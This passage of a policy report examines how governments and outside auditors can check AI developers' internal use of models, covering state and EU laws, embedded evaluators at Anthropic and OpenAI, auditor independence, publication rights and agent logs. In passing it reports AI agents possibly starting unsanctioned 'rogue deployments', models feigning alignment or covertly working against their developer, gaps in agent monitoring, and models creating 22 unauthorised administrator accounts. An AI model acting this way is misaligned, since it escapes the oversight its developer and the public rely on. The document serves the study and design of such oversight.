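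Because the framework must address internal use, the audit extends to models the public has never seen. The audit's value depends on how precise the framework is. Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework requires it to assess any model before more than 100 employees use it. An auditor could compare access records with assessment dates and find a breach. If the framework said only that the company assesses internal models "as appropriate", the auditor would struggle to find a breach, even if AI were running most of the research.

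The state may see little more of the audit than the public does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The developer can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

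In September 2026 California passed two laws that prepare for audits of AI developers without requiring them. Under SB 813, the state must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require developers to use one. A developer might still do so, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from its AI.

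AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, they must join a state register before selling audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet independence rules, keep their records for ten years, and disclose material gaps in the evidence or access they had. These disclosures would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but the law requires auditors to give the report only to the company.

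Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. The group had made no recommendation by early October 2026 and is due to report in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

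### The European Commission's powers

The European Union relies more on a regulator with its own powers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 has developers publish much of their information, while the AI Act requires them to disclose directly to regulators. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

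These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Their access may include source code. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

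Those powers are weakest for the hypothetical developer's model, because most of the duties depend on the company placing a model on the European market. The Act excludes research and development that takes place before a model is placed on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that guide interpretation, also exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. The developer could claim that exemption, but the Commission could reply that a model that writes the training code for a commercial product is essential to that product. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a developer that keeps its best model for research has a plausible argument that most of the Act does not apply to it.

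The European texts address self-improvement more explicitly than the American laws do. A recital of the AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. Under the Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply, loss of control is one of the risks that signatories must always assess. The Code also lists automating AI research and self-improvement among the capabilities to consider when identifying risks. Signatories send the Commission their safety frameworks and a report on each model they place on the market.

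But the Code sets no standard figure for research automation that all signatories must report. Chan, Winter and colleagues include the Code and the state laws among reporting frameworks that either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify what companies should report about it.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The United States government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary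 and legally unenforceable.

Under the accord, an external auditor could examine a company's internal models if the company allowed it, and the consequences of refusing are political. In Illinois, an auditor has a legal right to the materials the audit requires, and the developer faces a penalty if no audit takes place.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements for AI into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, supports it, and in September Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote, Jefferson Public Radio reported. How much the bill would help in checking limits on self-improvement would depend largely on whether models had to be tested before internal use.

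A federal law could also replace parts of the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules that the state has approved as equivalent. Illinois will approve a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

| Instrument | Covers internal models? | Disclosure | Outside check | Maximum sanction | In force |
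|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Public framework; confidential summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Only if a developer volunteers | Verification organisations report yearly on their methods | Voluntary | Loss of designation for the organisation | 1 January 2027; state criteria due by 2028 |
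| California AB 1405 | Only if the audit in question does | Auditor's report to the company | Regulates auditors but requires no audit | Removal from the register and referral to authorities | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Public framework; transparency reports; incident reports | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
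| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Similar to California, plus redacted audit reports; incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mostly only if the company also places the model on the market | Technical documents, risk reports and serious incidents, to the Commission | Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
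| White House accord | Depends on what a company shows its auditor | No enforceable duty | External auditor, by promise | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Undecided | Undecided | Testing requirements | Undecided | Pending in Congress |

New York's original RAISE Act allowed much higher penalties than the current version, with $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

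### Proposals for reporting on research automation

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues proposed that governments obtain much more information about automated research. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They are concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research makes years of progress in months or less. They want policymakers to consider making developers report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, and to fund outside organisations that can measure those indicators.

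Some of the information would help governments judge whether such an acceleration is likely. Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*, which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it stays above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

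The estimates are based on limited historical data. To improve them, researchers need to know how each developer divides its research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. None of the state laws requires developers to report this.

Other indicators would show whether an acceleration had begun, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. The figures would be comparable only if developers counted contributions in the same way.

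Developers would also report how they decide to expand internal use of a research system, how they oversee the system, what part it plays in high-stakes research decisions, and which incidents it has caused. This is closest to what the state laws already require, since a framework must cover extensive internal use. The reports would add facts about particular systems and could include incidents much less serious than death or bodily injury.

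Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest options that go beyond reporting. Governments could require independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally. They could also place outside auditors or supervisors inside some companies. The paper's precedents are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

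The strictest rules would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold. Regulators would not have to rely on training computation, but they would need a good test of research ability. The paper warns that governments could abuse powers over AI development, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. Powers to halt research carry more of this risk than a duty to report figures, but a government could also use selective inspections to burden a company it disliked.

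### The case for transparency without fixed standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, opposes government safety standards for now. He accepts that developers should set their own safeguards, but he wants outsiders to check that they comply. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he argues that officials do not know enough to design good standards for automated research and would probably make safety worse if they tried. He also argues that more advanced AI will change which safeguards are possible and which are desirable.

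Ball compares the situation to a stock market with financial statements but no auditors. Walmart could publish its income, but investors could not tell whether the figure was right. Private auditors under public oversight solve that problem without government officials inspecting every company's books. In AI, he writes, people settle such questions "by arguing about them on the internet", as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first model release after SB 53 took effect.

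Illinois has since adopted much of this design, with company-written frameworks and private audits. The comparison with accounting is weaker in one respect, because financial auditors check accounts against principles that all companies share, while an Illinois auditor checks a developer mainly against a framework the developer wrote. Two companies could therefore pass with very different limits on self-improvement, or with none. Standard indicators like those Chan, Winter and colleagues propose would give audits some common basis without requiring any particular safeguard, so someone who accepts Ball's argument against standards could still support them.

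Developers reasonably object that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Knowing how a company divides computing power between experiments and training, or how it gained efficiency, could help a rival, and a government office that stores such information becomes a target for spies. The state laws address this with confidential summaries, redactions and inspection on the company's premises. These measures protect secrets, but they can also hide the most important information, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its most informative evidence. A better compromise would let a small number of cleared officials read the full report on the company's premises, even if the public saw only a redacted version.

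Ball responds to the objection about cost by estimating that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average. He based the estimate on an AI analysis of SEC data and some web searches. For the hypothetical developer, 0.10% would be $20 million a year. AI audits might cost more at first because few people have the skills and the methods are unsettled. The $500 million revenue threshold at least exempts small companies.

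The estimate also shows a weakness in Illinois's penalties. Even if an audit cost the hypothetical developer a tenth of that, or $2 million, it would cost twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. A company that considered only direct costs could save money by skipping its first audit. It would also have to consider its reputation, a lawsuit from the Attorney General and higher penalties for later violations. Still, the law would deter more if penalties rose with revenue, as they do in the European Union.

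The objection that rules are premature applies even to mandatory audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind both of the state's auditor bills, replies that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run only for show. Who is right depends a good deal on what the law specifies. Companies can more easily turn a duty to "assess internal risks" into a box-ticking exercise than a duty to report how much computing power their AI researchers used last quarter.

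Waiting is also risky. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments must prepare before it starts. Ball's doubts about official competence are a good reason to delay rules on how companies train or contain their models, but a weaker reason to delay collecting figures. A regulator can revise a poorly chosen indicator the following year but cannot easily reconstruct measurements that nobody took.

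## Choosing auditors and settling their access, pay and right to publish

Illinois's mandatory audits do not begin until 2028. Until then, outsiders in the United States can examine a developer's internal work mostly on terms the developer accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to very different terms in the autumn of 2026.

The two sides have to settle who the auditors are, who chooses and pays them, what they may see, how long they stay, who may edit their report and what happens if the company refuses a request. One bad term can undo several good ones. For example, if auditors can read everything but publish nothing, only the company learns what they found.

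### Four levels of assurance

How much access auditors need depends on what they are meant to conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). Some of its 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other groups that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in promoting audits but also know what companies have so far been willing to show.

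| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information that the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
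| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems and procedures | The same with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence that the auditor need not trust the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that a named employee approves every large training run. An AAL-1 auditor might check the approvals the company hands over. At AAL-2, the auditor might also compare them with the computing cluster's records and interview the engineers who started the runs. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out a second cluster that the company kept out of its records. Promises about autonomy and self-improvement mostly concern what a company does with its models, so auditors need at least AAL-2 to check them.

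### Who does the auditing

Few people are qualified to audit AI developers. An auditor has to understand how companies train the newest models and notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model only pretended to share its developer's aims. Most people with this knowledge work for developers or used to. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she said METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Money is not the main obstacle, since METR secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

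Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would make audits more credible but worsen the shortage of auditors. A narrower rule could bar people only from auditing a company they had recently worked for. They could still audit its rivals, although developers already worry about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors.

Consulting firms can recruit faster than a nonprofit and are used to handling clients' secrets, but they often have other business with the companies they would audit. Government inspectors have legal authority, and a company cannot dismiss them. But governments would have to hire from the same small group of experts, usually at much lower salaries than developers pay.

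Developers began choosing embedded evaluators in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He pledged to let independent observers work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators similar access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

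Six days after the essay, Anthropic appointed the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They can also check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments, which most earlier outside testers did not attempt.

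In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. On 16 November OpenAI reached agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

### Who appoints and pays them

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, and its staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to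 some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

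Andersen had expertise and a permanent presence, and it still approved misleading accounts. Its income gave it a strong reason to keep Enron satisfied.

Critics see a similar conflict at Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluations. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. In December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if its fee for the evaluation stayed the same.

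On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As The Straits Times reported, the letter set these minimum conditions for the organisations that do the work:

- AI developers should not own or govern them.
- They should have no other significant business with developers.
- They should accept no payment that depends on their findings.

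The joint business group makes it doubtful that Accenture could meet the second condition. Anthropic's public statements only partly address this problem. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Until then it plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. In October Anthropic also said that evaluators of the most advanced models need economic and operational independence from the company they evaluate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Using several evaluators helps because METR could contradict Accenture, but it does not remove Accenture's own conflict of interest.

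METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it refuses payment for its assessments. According to its profile page, it relies mainly on donations and will not take them from employees of the leading AI companies, but it does accept large amounts of free model use from developers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. One such tie is to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and a major funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations. This link is much weaker than a fee from Anthropic, but METR should disclose it in its reports on the company.

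The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year randomised experiment there. Ordinarily, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

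The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the central fund. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than an audit of a research laboratory. But developers could copy the basic design by paying a levy into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay the auditors it appoints. Anthropic's support for pooled funding suggests that at least one large developer might accept this.

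### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the Act, companies still pay their auditors, but managers have less influence over them.

| Rule in the Act | Weakness it addressed | Nearest equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers and inspects audit firms and can discipline them | The profession had largely policed itself | California will register some AI auditors from 2029 |
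| Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit | Consulting fees gave auditors a reason to please clients | The researchers' open letter; independence rules in California from 2029 |
| Independent directors appoint the auditor and set its pay | Managers chose the people who checked their work | A board committee under the voluntary White House accord |
| The lead audit partner must change after five years, and auditors must wait a year before taking a top finance job at a client | Auditors grew close to clients or hoped to work for them | Proposals for cooling-off periods |
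| The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the accounts, with prison for knowingly false certification | Executives could claim that they had not known | Fines on the company for materially false statements in California and Illinois |

Personal certification would be easy to adapt. Every three months, a chief executive could sign a statement that the company had given its auditors a complete list of training runs above a stated size. The chief executive would then have a strong personal reason to ask whether the list was complete before signing, though the signature would not prove that it was.

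There is fairly good evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, could inspect with those in countries that did not allow it to. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed.

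The Act's overall effect is harder to judge. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act had caused the improvement was weak. Serious faults in audits also remain common. The oversight board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board deliberately picks many riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

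Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, run as a nonprofit with government-approved standards. Such a body could begin by repeating a sample of auditors' work, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

But AI auditors would still lack shared standards. In accounting, such standards can be precise enough to settle a dispute. For example, Enron kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in separate partnerships. The rules then required outside investors to supply at least 3% of such a partnership's capital. One partnership, Chewco, turned out not to meet this requirement, so Enron had to add it to the accounts and restate its earlier profits.

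AI auditors have no equivalent of the 3% test for deciding whether AI has "dramatically" accelerated research. Financial auditors can also confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, but almost all records of an internal training run belong to the developer.

An oversight board for AI auditors would therefore have to write standards as well as enforce them. It could start with facts that are easy to define, such as whether an agent acted without authorisation, and leave questions about the speed of research until that can be measured better.

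### What auditors may see

METR tested how much several competing companies would show the same outsider. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving.

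METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think these deployments could have withstood serious efforts to stop them. The pilot also showed that four rival companies would let one outsider examine unreleased models and publish a joint report. But METR depended on the companies for much of its information about internal use, and it could not walk through their offices or search their records.

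Embedded evaluators can see more. At Anthropic, METR's six researchers have roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Not seeing the architecture could make it harder for METR to measure AI's effect on research, because a change in a model's design may explain why training became more efficient.

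OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The table lists the November agreements and an earlier pilot at OpenAI, which The Straits Times described in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Team or time | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, July to August 2026 | One researcher each, three weeks | The system that monitors internal agents | Escorted on site |
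| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models could work against OpenAI covertly, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can readily speak to |
| METR | First phase covers one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
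| Goodfire | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

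OpenAI also gets to approve each member of some assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the approval right is a concern regardless of who reports it. A company needs some say over who enters its offices, for security reasons, but an open-ended veto would also let it remove an awkward examiner, as Enron did with Carl Bass. A better contract would limit the veto to stated security grounds and let the assessor disclose how often the company used it.

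OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different points in training, which is far more than a public interface offers. Assessors may also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also said that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. This may be true, because the accord promised independent assessments and left open how much assessors would see.

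None of this amounts to employee-like access. The four assessors also won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, Apollo might establish that a model had not tried to undermine OpenAI, but not check whether staff had approved the model's work as company policy required.

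In October 2026, METR proposed a higher standard, under which outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to this standard, and its arrangement has the main features of AAL-2. OpenAI's agreements give assessors AAL-2 evidence on particular subjects but do not allow the company-wide examination that AAL-2 requires.

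### How long they stay

Outside evaluators have often had very little time. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and, according to Mother Jones, spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

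A short visit is enough for a narrow test. In three weeks, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. But OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, and the evaluators assessed it as it stood on or before the day they arrived. OpenAI later said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit finding state the conditions under which it remains valid and lapse when those conditions change. A finding about a monitoring system might lapse when the company connects a new kind of agent to it.

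American nuclear regulators have used resident inspectors since the late 1970s and expanded the practice after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two at each operating power plant. Its rules have long required the plant's owner to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The Commission normally moves inspectors after seven years at most, to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect.

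The plants' owners pay much of the cost through fees to the Commission, which employs the inspectors, so a plant manager who dislikes an inspector cannot hire another. This is the main difference between the inspectors and Andersen's staff at Enron, who were also stationed there permanently.

Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. Signs of the leak had been building up for years. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have found or prevented the damage, and that its inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information.

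A nuclear plant also changes slowly compared with an AI company, and inspectors follow detailed procedures that the Commission has developed over decades. METR's team has no such procedures and far more to examine. According to Anthropic's August figures, about 5,000 agents were running on its most-used internal platform alone for every researcher on METR's six-person team. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

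Six people can, however, choose what to examine without telling the company in advance. If they draw a random sample of agents each week, nobody at the company knows which records they will check. A permanent team could also arrive within hours of an incident, before memories fade or staff delete routine logs. For unannounced checks and fast incident response, a few resident evaluators are more useful than a large team that visits once a year.

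### Who may edit the report

Developers have good reasons to want some control over publication. A report could expose trade secrets or reveal how to get round a safeguard. Evaluators can also suffer security breaches. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes protections that include outside security advisers, at least one security audit a year and automatic escalation of alerts not resolved within 12 hours.

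A developer may treat an embarrassing fact as a secret. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

Anthropic now has three tiers of evaluators. First-tier evaluators, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. The third tier, whose only member so far is METR, adds employee-like access on similar publication terms. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only if it falls into narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

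Infobae reports that Anthropic considers freedom to publish without prior restrictions a condition for evaluating the most advanced models. By that standard, its first-tier evaluators are not yet fully independent. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

The right to comment on redactions has already proved useful. When METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the strongest evidence about the acceleration of research, readers could give less weight to what remained. In the earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose redactions independently, so they could not have given readers a similar warning. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact.

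Apollo has somewhat better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. To publish information from conversations with employees, Apollo must either establish it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

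In its October terms, METR also asks for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A developer that cannot veto a report might still delay it until the model is obsolete. A contract could prevent this by giving the developer two weeks to request redactions, after which the auditor may publish.

Formal rights do not remove all pressure on auditors. The companies had no power to approve the Frontier Risk Report as a whole, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A regulator that could require companies to admit auditors would relieve much of this pressure, because METR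 would no longer risk losing access by annoying a company.

### When a developer refuses access

The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could leave the pilot without a public announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR offered this to persuade companies to join, and might not have recruited all four without it. But it prevented readers from knowing whether a fifth company had joined, seen METR's private report about it and withdrawn.

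A developer's refusal of an auditor's request can be evidence of a hidden breach. Suppose that 10% of developers are hiding a serious breach of their promises, and that 60% of those would refuse a particular request, while 10% of the others would refuse it for ordinary commercial reasons. Someone who learns of a refusal should then raise their estimate of the chance of a hidden breach from 10% to 40%. If the refusal stays secret, outsiders have no reason to change their estimate.

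Public companies have much less freedom to drop an auditor quietly. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must normally announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with what the company said. An auditor that cannot get enough evidence must qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and the Securities and Exchange Commission will generally not accept the accounts in either case. A company that keeps withholding evidence from its auditor could eventually lose its stock market listing.

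AI developers could adopt the first of these rules by contract. Before work began, the company and the auditor would announce the scope of the audit and agree that, if it ended early, either would disclose this within four days. The auditor would also list every significant request the company refused, give the company's reason, and say which conclusions it could not reach as a result. METR already promises to describe the limits on its access at Anthropic.

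A contract cannot do much about a developer that never lets an auditor in. Even in Illinois, the fine for a first missed audit will be small for a large developer. Investors, insurers and government customers could impose larger costs by making an audit a condition of doing business. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write such conditions into their purchasing rules.

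## Checking logs, code and the permissions given to AI agents

Auditors with access to a developer still have to work out from its records what thousands of AI agents have been doing. The software that runs an agent passes every instruction and result between the model and the computer, so it can record nearly everything the agent does. But the company usually keeps these records itself, and there are too many for anyone to read them all.

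### Which records to ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep logs of agents' activity, system documentation and information about the tools agents use. An auditor checking a limit on autonomy also needs to know what people authorised the agents to do. In the table, a tool call is a model's request to run a command, open a file or use another program.

| Record | What an auditor can learn | What it leaves open |
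|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tool calls and written reasoning | What a person asked for and which commands the agent issued | Whether the computer ran the command in the record |
| Code changes, with author and approver | Who or what wrote a change, and who accepted it | Whether the approver read it |
| Training-run launches | When a run began, with which code and data, from which account | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
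| Credentials | Which accounts and keys can reach which systems | Which agent used a key that several share |
| Lists of permitted actions | What the company meant to allow | What its systems enforce |

Permissions are often the quickest to check, because an auditor can compare lists without reading transcripts. On 20 July 2026, while responding to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on an internal store of software packages. An auditor could have found them by comparing the store's administrator accounts with those that staff had authorised.

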